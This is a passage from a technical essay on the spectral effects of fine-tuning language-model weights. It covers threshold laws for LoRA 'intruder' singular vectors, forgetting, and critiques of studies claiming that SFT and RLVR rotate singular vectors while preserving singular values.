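Now suppose a and b are in "generic position", meaning they have no special relationship with W's singular vectors. Then (a · uᵢ)² averages 1/n, and the products (a · uᵢ)(b · vᵢ) have random signs and cancel. What remains is

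a · u = θφ(z)(b · v), where φ(z) = (1/n) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

The same argument gives b · v = θφ(z)(a · u). Both can hold, with nonzero overlaps, only if θφ(z) = 1.

As z rises from just above σ₁, φ(z) falls steadily towards zero. The equation therefore has a solution above σ₁ only if θ is larger than

θ̄ = 1/φ(z₀), with z₀ just above σ₁

For a rectangular matrix with c equal to the shorter side divided by the longer one, φ averages over the singular values and the threshold is

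θ̄ = D(z₀)^(−1/2), with D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z]

The threshold depends only on W's spectrum. If many singular values lie close to σ₁, φ is large and the threshold is low, because the many old directions with those singular values reinforce the added term. If nearly all the singular values lie far below σ₁, the threshold is close to σ₁.

For the earlier 4,096 × 4,096 random matrix, whose entries have standard deviation s and whose largest singular value is about 128s, the threshold is 64s.

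| Strength of added term | Size relative to W | Largest singular value of sum | Cosine of leading left vector with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48s | 1.2% | 128s | 0 |
| 64s | 1.6% | 128s | 0 |
| 80s | 2.0% | 131s | 0.60 |
| 96s | 2.3% | 139s | 0.75 |
| 128s | 3.1% | 160s | 0.87 |

The cosines are limits for very large matrices. An update only 2% as large as W can replace W's leading singular vector. At that strength, the cosine between the new leading vector and the old one is typically about 0.17, well below the threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm would classify the new vector as an intruder.

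*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the general theorem behind the law. The theorem assumes that the update is randomly positioned relative to W and that W has no isolated singular values above the bulk. Trained adapters and weights can break both assumptions, so the formula must be tested on them.

Applying the formula also requires choosing how far above σ₁ to evaluate it. A real matrix has finitely many singular values, so φ goes to infinity at σ₁ and the threshold there would be zero. Xie and Alanwar use z₀ = σ₁(1 + m). Changing m from 0.0001 to 0.03 changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five ordinary language models they studied. This variation is tolerable, but it means the law still depends on an adjustable choice, despite having "no fitted parameters".

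### Tests on trained adapters

For a LoRA update (α/r)BA, the strongest term has strength (α/r)σ₁(BA). Xie and Alanwar multiply the whole update by a number s, so the predicted threshold is

s* = θ̄ / ((α/r)σ₁(BA))

The adapter as trained has s = 1. If s* is below 1, the law predicts that it already has an intruder.

They trained 18 adapters for seven models, at ranks 16 and 256, and varied s over a hundredfold range for every adapted matrix. This produced 9,840 scans, nearly two-thirds of them from OLMoE, whose layers each contain 64 separate expert networks. The measured threshold was the first s at which any of the top ten singular vectors had a best match below 0.5. On average across adapters, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82% of matrices.

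The share of matrices with intruders at s = 1 varied widely between models. At rank 256 it was 0% for OLMo-2, 8–17% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and 91% for Mistral. It was 45% for Mamba, which has no attention layers, so intruders aren't limited to models with attention. The task mattered less than the model. Adapters trained on code, chat or summarisation produced intruders in 61–79% of Mistral's matrices but only 4–5% of Qwen's.

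The 82% is less impressive than it looks, because thresholds within one adapter are similar to each other. Assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold gets 83% within a factor of two. Finding that median requires running the scans, so it can't replace a prediction, and a constant can't rank matrices. But the law isn't clearly the best way to rank them. Its predictions had a mean rank correlation of 0.66 with the measured thresholds, while replacing θ̄ with σ₁ gave 0.72 (with 71% of matrices within a factor of two). All these predictions except the constant also divide by σ₁(BA), and neither comparison shows how much of the ranking comes from that division alone.

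The law does better at predicting which matrices have an intruder at s = 1. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, from the same adapter, it ranks them correctly 89% of the time on average. Ignoring isolated singular values at the top of W's spectrum raises the mean rank correlation to 0.90 but makes the predicted thresholds too low. The geometric mean of the thresholds predicted with and without these values is within a factor of two of the actual threshold for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing their own adapters, which weakens that result, but it then reached 99.7% on six adapters that other people had trained. I think this is the strongest evidence for the law.

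Real intruders usually appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Xie and Alanwar call this an "anti-alignment bias", but some of it arises because an adapter has many terms, any of which may cross the threshold first. Most of the error disappeared when the prediction used the first term to cross and each term's measured overlap with W's singular vectors.

The prediction for generic position gives the strength at which a term with random directions would become an intruder. Trained adapters produce intruders at nearly the same strength. An intruder is therefore evidence that the update is strong and concentrated relative to W's spectrum, but its presence provides very little information about what the model learned. Any such information has to come from the intruder's direction.

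### Concentrated and diffuse updates

Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates for about 24 Qwen matrices. The updates all had the same Frobenius norm, twice the threshold θ̄, and differed only in their directions and in how their energy was distributed.

| Update | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Generic | Intruders in every matrix, at the predicted s of 0.5 |
| Concentrated | Along W's leading vectors | No intruders |
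| Concentrated | Along vectors in the middle of W's spectrum | New leading value at about s = 0.5, no intruder |
| Spread over 16 directions | Generic | Intruders at about three times the strength |
| Spread out | Along W's leading vectors | No intruders |

In the third row, the update strengthens an old direction until it becomes the leading one. The algorithm doesn't count it as an intruder because it still matches an old vector. In the fourth row, dividing the energy equally among 16 directions makes each one four times weaker, so intruders should need four times the strength. They appeared at three times the strength because the strongest combination of the 16 directions crosses the threshold sooner than a single direction would.

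The same law explains why no intruders appear after full fine-tuning. The update's energy was spread over about 385 directions in fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and about 345 in fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The update's strongest term outside W's leading subspace was below the threshold in all 420 matrices, typically by a factor of 100 to 200.

Spreading probably does not fully explain the gap. Dividing a fixed energy equally among 385 directions instead of one makes the strongest direction about 20 times weaker, but Qwen's rank-16 adapter for instruction-following was some 50 times closer to its typical threshold than the fully fine-tuned model, at about four times below it. Xie and Alanwar say the two kinds of update have comparable energy. Judging by their numbers, though, it seems that the full update was also smaller, or that much of its energy lay in the leading subspace, which this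 measure leaves out.

An adapter with a high nominal rank can still produce an update concentrated in a few directions. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports that the gradients of LoRA's matrices had an effective rank close to 1 regardless of the adapter's rank. Concentration also depends on the type of training. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the update became more concentrated during training at all four learning rates they tried. With SFT at intermediate learning rates, it began to spread out after about 25 steps. They traced the difference to reinforcement learning's subtraction of the average reward for each prompt, because training on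 the model's own correct answers without this subtraction behaved like SFT.

At equal norm, a more concentrated update is closer to the threshold, so reinforcement learning might produce more intruders. But developers usually run it at much lower learning rates, which makes the update smaller.

### Wedin's bound in practice

Before running their scans, Xie and Alanwar planned to use Wedin's theorem to limit how far the leading subspaces could rotate. They required that, in at least 30% of matrices at s = 1, the update be smaller than half the spectral gap so that the bound wouldn't be vacuous. None of the 9,840 scans met this condition.

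The bound was vacuous even for OLMo-2's rank-256 adapter, which had no intruders. In the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, neighbouring singular values are s/32 apart on average, so the bound usually becomes vacuous once an update's strength exceeds s/64. Gaps between the largest singular values are wider than average, but still smaller than s. A single added term in generic position needs a strength of 64s, about 4,000 times as much, to become a leading direction. Between these strengths the theorem guarantees nothing, even though most updates will create no intruder.

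The threshold law covers that range, but it holds almost always for generic directions and isn't guaranteed in every case. It also doesn't limit how much singular vectors can rotate among themselves when their singular values are nearly equal.

### Update strength, learning rate and forgetting

Forgetting tends to begin at strengths near the predicted threshold. Xie and Alanwar scaled 16 adapters up and down and recorded the strength at which perplexity on Wikipedia text first exceeded 1.5 times the original model's. This strength was usually somewhat higher than the adapter's median measured threshold, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86.

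They then tested whether strengthening the matrices past their thresholds does more damage than strengthening the others. With Mistral's rank-256 adapter, strengthening only those past their thresholds raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340. Strengthening only the others, with the same total Frobenius norm, raised it to 39. They call this a 240-fold difference, but perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which rose by 7.6 in the first case and 2.1 in the second, a ratio of under four. For Qwen and Llama, the rise in perplexity differed by a factor of only about 1.5.

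The practical proposal is to cap each matrix's α so that its strongest term is at 70% of the threshold. Xie and Alanwar compared this with retraining at half the learning rate, again on Mistral at rank 256. The ranges in the middle row cover several versions of the α reduction.

| | Rise in perplexity on Wikipedia text | School maths problems solved | Sentence-completion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
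| Original adapter | 4.71 | 64.6% | 53.4% |
| Reduced α | 1.77 (per-matrix cap) | 66.0–68.4% | 57.8–58.5% |
| Half the learning rate | 1.12 | 68.8% | 59.0% |

The cap reduced forgetting by 62%, and halving the learning rate reduced it by 76% with task results at least as good. Lowering α by the same factor for every matrix, to match the cap's average strength, worked about as well as the cap. So most of the benefit came from a weaker update, and choosing a separate limit for each matrix added little. These comparisons also approximate the control that the earlier intervention lacked, and they give little reason to think that intruders need special treatment.

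The threshold was more useful for deciding whether to make the update weaker at all. Qwen's adapter was well below its thresholds, and halving its learning rate reduced a small rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14 without improving the task. A developer could have predicted this from the weights and one earlier training run. (The rule needs that run to estimate how strong the trained adapter will be.)

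Other studies also find that the learning rate has a large effect. *CapTrack* (2026) found that raising LoRA's learning rate and raising its rank had similar effects, improving performance on the new task but increasing forgetting. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning when each method used its best learning rate for mathematics. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods and concluded that poorly tuned learning rates had exaggerated the advantages of newer variants over the original. We therefore can't learn much about LoRA and full fine-tuning themselves by comparing their intruders at a single learning rate each.

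LoRA may forget more when it is trained on several tasks in a row, even if it forgets little after one. *GAIN* (2026) used a learning rate at which LoRA forgot almost nothing after one domain, and still measured 10.2% average forgetting after eight. It concludes that the problem is structural rather than a result of tuning. But eight small updates can add up to a large one, so the forgetting could come from the total size of the change rather than from LoRA's structure. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Every task added intruders, and LoRA lost earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, especially at the lowest ranks. They report using the same training settings as in their single-task runs, in which case the lowest ranks also had the highest learning rates.

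## Whether singular values stay fixed while singular vectors turn

Full fine-tuning rarely adds new leading directions to a matrix, but it does turn the existing ones. Some researchers go further and say that fine-tuning barely changes the singular values and mostly turns the singular vectors, so whatever the model learned must be in the vectors. Jin and colleagues concluded this in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, and He and Cao (2026) based a general formula for fine-tuning on a similar idea in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*.

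Singular values often stay nearly fixed during training while singular vectors turn. But a small random update has the same effect, and a model learns nothing from it. To conclude that what a model learns is stored in the singular vectors, we need experiments that edit one part of the decomposition or hold it fixed.

Singular vectors don't always turn much. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning preserved both the leading singular vectors and the singular values in most of the models it studied, with vision-language models the main exceptions. Perturbation theory would predict stable leading vectors, since their singular values tend to be far apart.

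### What a random update would do

The diagonal numbers eⱼⱼ, which change the singular values, are min(m, n) of the mn numbers eᵢⱼ. In an m × n update with no preferred direction, their expected share of the energy is therefore

min(m, n) / (mn) = 1 / max(m, n)

When the larger side is 4,096, the list of singular values typically changes by 1/64, or 1.6%, of the Frobenius norm of ΔW. If fine-tuning moves the matrix by 1% of its own norm in a random direction, the singular values move by only about 0.016% of that norm, so the spectra before and after would look identical on a plot.

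This calculation needs a correction when the update is large. A random update is nearly perpendicular to W, so it slightly increases the matrix's Frobenius norm, and the singular values must grow too. If the norm of ΔW is ε times that of W, this growth alone is about ε/2 of the update's norm, which is 0.5% for a 1% update but 5%, well above 1.6%, for a 10% update.

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem in *ISO* by using the first-order terms directly. Their score is

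κ = max(m, n) · Σ eⱼⱼ² / ‖ΔW‖_F²

A random update has an expected κ of 1. A κ far below 1 would mean that training changes the singular values much less than a random update would, and a κ far above 1 would mean that it changes them much more.

### Measured changes in singular values

Zhu and colleagues computed κ for public models trained with RLVR or SFT. The ranges below are averages for different types of matrix.

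| Training | Starting model | Change in singular values, relative to the matrix's norm | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, over 3,000 updates | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | about 0.01% | 1.02–1.35 |
| RLVR | Qwen2.5-14B | about 0.0006% | 1.4–3.2 |
| SFT on long reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | roughly 1–10% | 89–1,364 |
| SFT on long reasoning | Qwen2.5-14B | about 1%, but 40% for W_O | 117–4,810 |

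The RLVR models are close to the random reference. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B themselves and checked it every ten updates. The change in singular values stayed at about 1.6% of the distance the weights had moved, and random updates would give 1.0% to 2.0% for matrices of that model's sizes. They conclude that the spectra stay close to the original, but that this is no evidence that training specifically preserves them. Jin and colleagues had inferred from similarly stable spectra that fine-tuning mainly re-orients a matrix, but a random update would also mainly re-orient it.

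SFT gives a very different result, with κ in the hundreds or thousands. He and Cao found that SFT preserves the distribution of singular values, which seems at first to contradict this result. But for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both studies compared the original model with the same checkpoint, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training the original on reasoning text from its larger R1 model.

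He and Cao divided each new singular value by the old value of the same rank. Within each matrix, the ratio was nearly the same for the top 90% of values, and it was also nearly the same across layers for matrices of the same type.

| Starting model | Instruction-tuned version, all matrices | DeepSeek version, W_V | DeepSeek version, W_O | DeepSeek version, other matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.951 | 1.355 | 0.97 |
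| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.90–0.91 | 0.974 | 1.380 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 0.993 | 1.411 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.986 | 1.395 | 0.99 |

The singular values in these models did change, in some cases by 10% or 40%, but they changed together. Multiplying a matrix by a constant keeps the shape of its spectrum, which He and Cao emphasise, but it also puts all of the update's energy into the singular values, which κ measures. The two studies' numbers therefore agree. The 14B results also match, since factors of 0.99 and 1.395 correspond to changes of about 1% and 40%, so Zhu and colleagues probably used the same DeepSeek model there too.

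We estimate from He and Cao's means and standard deviations that a single scaling factor per matrix type explains 83% of the change in the 1.5B DeepSeek model's singular values for W_Q and over 99.9% for W_O. In the 14B model, W_O is 5,120 × 5,120, so κ can't exceed 5,120. Zhu and colleagues found the highest concentration in that matrix type, at 4,810, which means that about 94% of its update was a change in singular values. A useful test would be to subtract the best constant multiple of W from the fine-tuned matrix and compute κ again. If κ fell close to 1, one scaling factor per matrix would explain SFT's large scores.

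### What the common factor means

He and Cao interpret the scaling as a change of temperature, a setting that controls how sharply a model concentrates its choices. They are correct that multiplying both W_Q and W_K by 0.907 multiplies every attention score by 0.82, which spreads attention more evenly over the tokens. But the normalisation gains before these matrices also multiply the scores, and He and Cao found that the overall size of the gains had changed too, so the net temperature depends on both. W_O is applied after the attention softmax, so increasing it makes attention's contribution to the residual stream larger relative to everything else, rather than changing the temperature.

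They also present the large factor for W_O as a signature of reasoning models, and suggest that it encourages longer chains of reasoning. All four models behind this claim come from DeepSeek. The ratio of the W_O factor to the W_V factor is 1.42, 1.42, 1.42 and 1.41 in the four models, which is close to the square root of 2 (1.414). Learning to reason seems unlikely to produce the same constant in models from two families and of four sizes. A fixed rescaling somewhere in DeepSeek's training or conversion software is a more natural explanation, although the weights alone can't confirm it.

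This also weakens the comparison between SFT and RLVR. The SFT results in *ISO* appear to come entirely from DeepSeek's distilled models. The 14B comparison controls for the starting weights, but the data, objectives and optimisation settings still differ, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Jin and colleagues ran their own SFT with a learning rate of one millionth and found that singular values in the first attention layer changed by at most about 0.005, with no systematic increase or decrease. They found much the same under RLVR. SFT therefore doesn't always rescale the weights, and the learning rate, weight decay or length of training may matter more than the objective.

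Weight decay could explain the uniform 0.90 in the instruction-tuned Qwen-Math models, because it multiplies all matrices by the same factor. But with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, it would need about 100,000 steps, which is a lot for fine-tuning.

Papers also differ in what they count as a small change. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* describes spectra with relative distances generally below 0.03 as nearly preserved, while Zhu and colleagues describe a distance of about 0.01 as a substantial change. The first description is relative to the size of the matrix, and the second is relative to the change RLVR produces.

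### Whether rotation costs less

Jin and colleagues tried to explain in an appendix why training would rather turn singular vectors than change singular values. They consider two linear layers that compute W₂W₁x. Let A be a skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A) and η a small step size, so that R = I + ηA is a rotation to first order. Replacing W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ turns singular vectors in both matrices but leaves the product W₂W₁ unchanged to first order. (The appendix mixes two conventions for the order of multiplication, and this version uses y = Wx throughout.)

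They then compare the squared Frobenius norms of the two kinds of weight change. The rotation changes the weights by an amount proportional to η, so its squared norm is proportional to η². They say that changing the singular values by an amount proportional to η has a squared norm proportional to η, which would be far larger.

The squared change is proportional to η² whenever the change itself is proportional to η, whether the update changes singular values or rotates singular vectors. For the earlier matrix with singular values 20 and 5, raising both values by 1% gives a squared change of 0.2² + 0.05² = 0.0425. Rotating its output directions by 0.01 radians gives the same squared change, 0.01² × (400 + 25) = 0.0425.

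Weight decay penalises the squared norm of the whole matrix. Rotating the singular vectors doesn't change this squared norm, but raising the singular values by 1% increases it from 425 to about 434, an increase proportional to η. Lowering them by 1% reduces it by about the same amount, so weight decay pushes the singular values down instead of keeping them fixed.

The proposed rotation also leaves the loss unchanged, so a plain gradient step doesn't move the weights in that direction. Even if training did mostly rotate the weights this way, the rotation wouldn't change the model's behaviour, which is the opposite of what Jin and colleagues want to show. The argument also doesn't apply to feed-forward layers, which they include, because with a nonlinear function between the two matrices, most rotations of the hidden neurons would change the layer's output.

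Some rotations need just a small weight update, but only because they hardly change the matrix. An example is turning the left and right singular vectors of two nearly equal singular values together.

### The evidence for coordinated rotation

He and Cao's formula is more specific than a claim that vectors turn. They say that fine-tuning turns the left and right singular vectors of each matrix by nearly the same orthogonal matrix Q, and scales the singular values by a common factor α:

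W′ ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

To test whether the left and right singular vectors rotate together, He and Cao computed Q₁ = UᵀU′ and Q₂ = VᵀV′ and measured how far Q₁ᵀQ₂ is from the identity. The distance was much smaller for fine-tuned models than for a pair of models with different pretraining. The pattern held for Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, for three models trained with reinforcement learning, and after every epoch of a short SFT run. They call this a fundamental law of how weights change after pretraining, and argue that SFT and reinforcement learning have essentially equivalent effects on the parameters.

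The perturbation formulas predict this pattern for any small update, because shared turning dominates wherever singular values are close. Two training methods can therefore both fit the pattern without having anything else in common. Smaller updates cause less opposed turning, which would also explain why the reinforcement learning models fitted the pattern even better than the SFT models.

The agreement is hard to judge from He and Cao's measure because they divide the Frobenius norm of Q₁ᵀQ₂ − I by n, the number of singular vectors. Two unrelated rotations would typically score √(2/n), which is only 0.036 for n = 1,536, so a low score means little unless it is compared with another score.

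He and Cao use a second measure, the distance of UᵀU′ from the identity, to show that the vectors turned. This measure is sensitive to the vectors' arbitrary signs. If no vector moved but the software returned half of them with flipped signs, the score would be √(2/n), the same as for unrelated vectors. Their formula doesn't correct for signs, so a high score doesn't establish that the vectors turned much. In their plots, individual similarities were concentrated along the diagonal, and the vectors with the largest singular values turned the least. They also describe fine-tuning as a perturbation of the original subspaces.

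They also prove that the singular vectors span the same spaces before and after fine-tuning, and take this to mean that the model keeps the spaces it formed in pretraining. But for a square matrix, and for the shorter side of a rectangular one, a complete set of singular vectors always spans the whole space, so the spaces would match even between unrelated networks. On the longer side, the proof assumes that VᵀV′ is exactly orthogonal, which already implies that the two spaces are equal.

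The formula does rule something out, however. If we write W′ in terms of the old singular vectors, it becomes

UᵀW′V ≈ αQΣQᵀ

and the right side is a symmetric matrix. The formula therefore can't describe any update in which eᵢⱼ and eⱼᵢ differ. In a random update, the part it misses has about half the energy.

In the earlier example, adding 0.01 to only the bottom-left entry of diag(1.01, 1.00) turns the leading left and right singular vectors by 22.6 and 22.4 degrees, so their rotations are almost perfectly coordinated. But the closest symmetric update, with 0.005 in each off-diagonal entry, misses 71% of the update's norm. Q₁ and Q₂ can therefore agree closely even when the formula leaves out much of what training did. He and Cao tested the formula on the whole fine-tuned matrix, most of which was already there before fine-tuning. A better test would measure how much of ΔW the formula recovers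 and compare that with the result for a random update.

### Reverting one side's vectors

He and Cao's most striking experiment tests whether the left and right rotations have to match. In every attention matrix of a fine-tuned model, they put the original singular vectors back on one side and kept the fine-tuned vectors on the other:

U′Σ′Vᵀ

They then tried to repair the damage by turning the restored vectors by the rotation they had measured on the other side:

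U′Σ′(VUᵀU′)ᵀ

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for two models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Model | Fine-tuned | One side reverted | Rotation reapplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 85.1% | 0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek reasoning model | 62.9% | 0% | 61.5% |

The reverted models produced nonsense on every task. Reverting one side does far more than undo the training, which explains the result more simply than He and Cao's conclusion that the shared rotation encodes the core of what the model learned.

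The "mix" update from earlier changes diag(1.01, 1.00) by 1% of its norm but turns both pairs of singular vectors by 31.7 degrees. The change is small because the two rotations nearly cancel. If we revert only one pair, the rotations no longer cancel, and the result differs from the fine-tuned matrix by 55% of its norm. This would ruin the matrix whether the original 1% change was useful or random noise.

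Arbitrary signs can do even more damage. Suppose the software flips the signs of both u₁′ and v₁′, as it is free to do. Combining −u₁′ with the old v₁ then reverses the first term of the matrix. If this happens to half the terms, the result is as far from the intended matrix as an unrelated one would be, even if nothing turned. He and Cao remove signs from their similarity plots by taking absolute values, but they describe no sign alignment for this experiment. (Zhu and colleagues do align signs before they combine singular vectors from different models in *ISO*.)

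The repair corrects both problems automatically. For a square matrix we can rewrite it as

(U′Σ′U′ᵀ)(UVᵀ)

Flipping the sign of a column of U′ has no effect because U′ appears twice, and flipping both vectors in an old pair leaves UVᵀ unchanged. Mixing vectors with nearly equal singular values on both sides makes almost no difference. The repaired matrix is therefore close to the fine-tuned one for any small update. If the update is random, the distance between them is 71% to 100% of the size of ΔW, whereas the reverted matrix in the example above was about 55 times the size of ΔW away from the fine-tuned one.

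The repaired matrix omits some of the difference between the left and right rotations, so the experiment does show that a model can lose part of its attention updates and still perform well. We can't tell how notable this is without a comparison that removes an equally large random part of each update. He and Cao's tables also compare the repaired models only with the fine-tuned ones, and we would need the original model's score to see how much of the improvement survived.

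The repair was less reliable in feed-forward layers. One version reduced the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy from 85.1% to 61.5%, and one version failed completely in the 14B reasoning model. He and Cao suggest that one side's rotation consistently leads the other's. But feed-forward matrices are rectangular, so the rotation measured on the longer side is only approximately orthogonal, and applying it to the shorter side introduces an error.

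A simple control would settle most of this. One could add a random update to the original weights, with the same singular values as the real ΔW, and then revert one side and repair it in exactly the same way. If accuracy again fell to zero and came back, the collapse would have nothing to do with what fine-tuning taught the model. A second version should align the signs and match each cluster of nearly equal singular values as a block before reverting anything. Any damage that remained would be better evidence that the pairing itself was learned. (Jin and colleagues restored both sides together in their experiments, which mostly avoids the mismatch.)

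### Keeping the original singular values

He and Cao also replaced the fine-tuned singular values with the original ones, multiplied by a rounded factor of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.4, while keeping the fine-tuned singular vectors. The instruction-tuned 1.5B model's accuracy hardly changed on GSM8K (85.1% to 85.6%) but fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on the harder MATH-500. The exact changes in the spectrum's shape were therefore mostly unnecessary for these tasks.

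In a control experiment, inserting the spectrum of a model with different pretraining reduced accuracy to zero. That model's singular values were on average 27–37% smaller, and the control used the same factors without correcting for this, so the drop could come from the wrong overall scale. The control should use a spectrum with the same norm but a different shape.

The reasoning models sometimes improved after the replacement. The 1.5B model's GSM8K accuracy rose from 62.9% to 69.5%, while its average answer shrank from 540 to 427 tokens. He and Cao stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, so shorter answers were more likely to finish. The higher score therefore may not reflect better reasoning. The best test of whether the common factor matters would be to remove it and restore the original values exactly. They did this, but measured only how evenly the attention was spread, which stayed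 fairly stable, and reported no task accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the singular values of an RLVR-trained model with the original ones and found that the model kept most of its gains from training. They use the term "spectral inheritance" for the idea that RLVR can reuse the original singular values. They also prove that the resulting matrix, U′ΣV′ᵀ, is as close to the trained matrix W′ as any matrix with the original singular values can be, and that its distance from W′ equals the change in the singular values.

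That distance was only 3% of how far RLVR had moved the weights. Restoring the values undid about 0.1% of the update's energy, and we would expect most of the gains to survive almost any edit this small. The reverse experiment, putting the RLVR model's values into the original model, gave no comparable gains, but it changed the original weights by only 3% of the full update. Neither result therefore shows that vectors matter more than values. DeepSeek's SFT models would be a much harder test, because changes in singular values make up a large part of their update.

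*ISO* also tests whether the singular vectors could have stayed within their old subspaces. It keeps the top 90% of singular terms, finds the best reconstruction of a given type, and measures how much of the change between two checkpoints remains unexplained. In a model trained by reinforcement learning for spatial reasoning and then robot manipulation, keeping both old subspaces left a median of 87% unexplained. Keeping only the output subspace left 45%, and keeping only the input subspace left 42%. When the old singular values were kept but the vectors on both sides could turn, 1.8% remained unexplained.

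But a trivial update can produce the same pattern. When only the top singular term of the mix is kept, the corresponding figures are 93%, 71%, 71% and 0.8%. The cutoff falls between two nearly equal singular values. Zhu and colleagues require a positive gap between them, but it can be this small. They also don't compare the result with a random update.

Training with the singular values fixed from the start is a better experiment. Zhu and colleagues' optimiser updates U and V. After each step, it makes their columns perpendicular again and rebuilds W with the original Σ. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after 400 updates, with the ordinary optimisers at their best tested learning rates.

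| Model | Before RLVR | AdamW | Muon | AdamW on the vectors, values fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.4 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.6 | 44.8 | 45.5 | 47.0 |

This shows directly that a model can make these gains without changing any singular value in the matrices trained this way. The results are from a revised version of the paper, after Zhu and colleagues found that their method had accidentally received an extra learning-rate adjustment. They also merged specialist models by combining their singular vectors and keeping the original singular values. The merged models scored slightly higher on average than those produced by the other merging methods they tried.

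The accuracy gain may not have come from fixing the singular values, because training U and V directly also changes the optimiser's steps. The gradient for U is GVΣ, so directions with larger singular values get larger gradients. When Zhu and colleagues let the singular values train as well, the 1.7B model scored 29.6 instead of 29.4. That comparison is limited because Adam moves each number by roughly the learning rate per step. If the singular values had the same learning rate as the vectors, one millionth, they could have moved by only about 0.0004 in 400 updates. Pion, another optimiser that preserves the spectrum, did worse than the best AdamW run on both models, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that preserving the spectrum is not enough to make an optimiser good.

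They also trained only the singular values, keeping the vectors fixed, and saw limited improvement. This comparison is very uneven because a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has only 4,096 singular values, while its singular vectors can turn in nearly 16.8 million independent ways. With the same learning rate, an Adam step on the values alone would change the matrix by only about 1/64 as much as a step on all its entries.

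The small number of parameters probably doesn't fully explain why training only the singular values works badly. A rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has only 8,192 parameters, and in the Thinking Machines experiments such adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics. An adapter can learn which input direction to connect to which output direction, while changing singular values can only strengthen or weaken connections the matrix already has. To separate the two explanations, one could train the strengths of 4,096 fixed random input-output pairs, starting from zero and with a properly tuned learning rate. If this worked as badly as training the singular values, the problem would be that the connections are fixed in advance, rather than anything specific to the matrix's own singular directions.

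## Rotation under reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

In the models compared so far, RLVR barely changed the singular values, while some SFT runs changed them a great deal. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues report that RLVR also rotates a matrix's leading singular subspaces much less than SFT does. They argue that the structure of the pretrained weights steers reinforcement learning away from the leading directions. The difference in rotation is clear, but this explanation is much less certain because the RLVR updates were also far smaller, which could account for the smaller rotation.

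### The measured angles

Zhu and colleagues compared SFT with RLVR in three sets of models, and in all three RLVR produced smaller principal angles between the old and new top-k subspaces. In the first set, developers had applied SFT and then RLVR to Qwen3-8B. The second centred on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model, which other developers had trained for over 3,000 further steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. In the third, another group had applied SFT and reinforcement learning separately to the same Qwen3-14B base model and reached similar mathematics scores with both.

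The paper shows these angles only in plots. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the measurements on Qwen3-8B with k = 512 and gives approximate values. It also includes on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model grades every token.

| Training | Starting model | Angles in a representative layer | Relative change in singular values |
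|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | base model | above 10° | about 0.001 |
| On-policy distillation | SFT model | about 1° | about 0.0001 |
| RLVR | SFT model | below 0.5° | about 0.00001 |

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) applied the same kind of measure to activations instead of weights, and again found much smaller angles for RLVR. In *ISO*, Zhu and colleagues compared singular vectors of the same rank before and after training. The vectors rotated mildly under RLVR, but under SFT they often became nearly perpendicular to the originals, and in that case we learn little from comparing vectors by rank.

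### Changes that rounding hides

RLVR also appears to leave most weights unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, SFT left between 0.6% and 19% of weights unchanged, and RLVR left between 36% and 92%. The paper compares weights in bfloat16, whose coarse spacing hides small changes. A weight near 0.02 has to move by about 0.00006 before its bfloat16 value changes. At a learning rate of one millionth, which is typical for RLVR, Adam needs about 60 steps in the same direction to move it that far, but only about four to change the bfloat16 value of a weight near 0.001.

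Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) likewise finds that the gradients are dense and that the learning rate is the main influence on sparsity. Developers keep the learning rate low in reinforcement learning because higher values destabilise training. In that paper's runs, this happened above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Small changes also add up. In *PRISM* (2026), the share of weights that had moved by more than 1% grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5–6% at step 960. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that sparsity falls as reinforcement learning continues.

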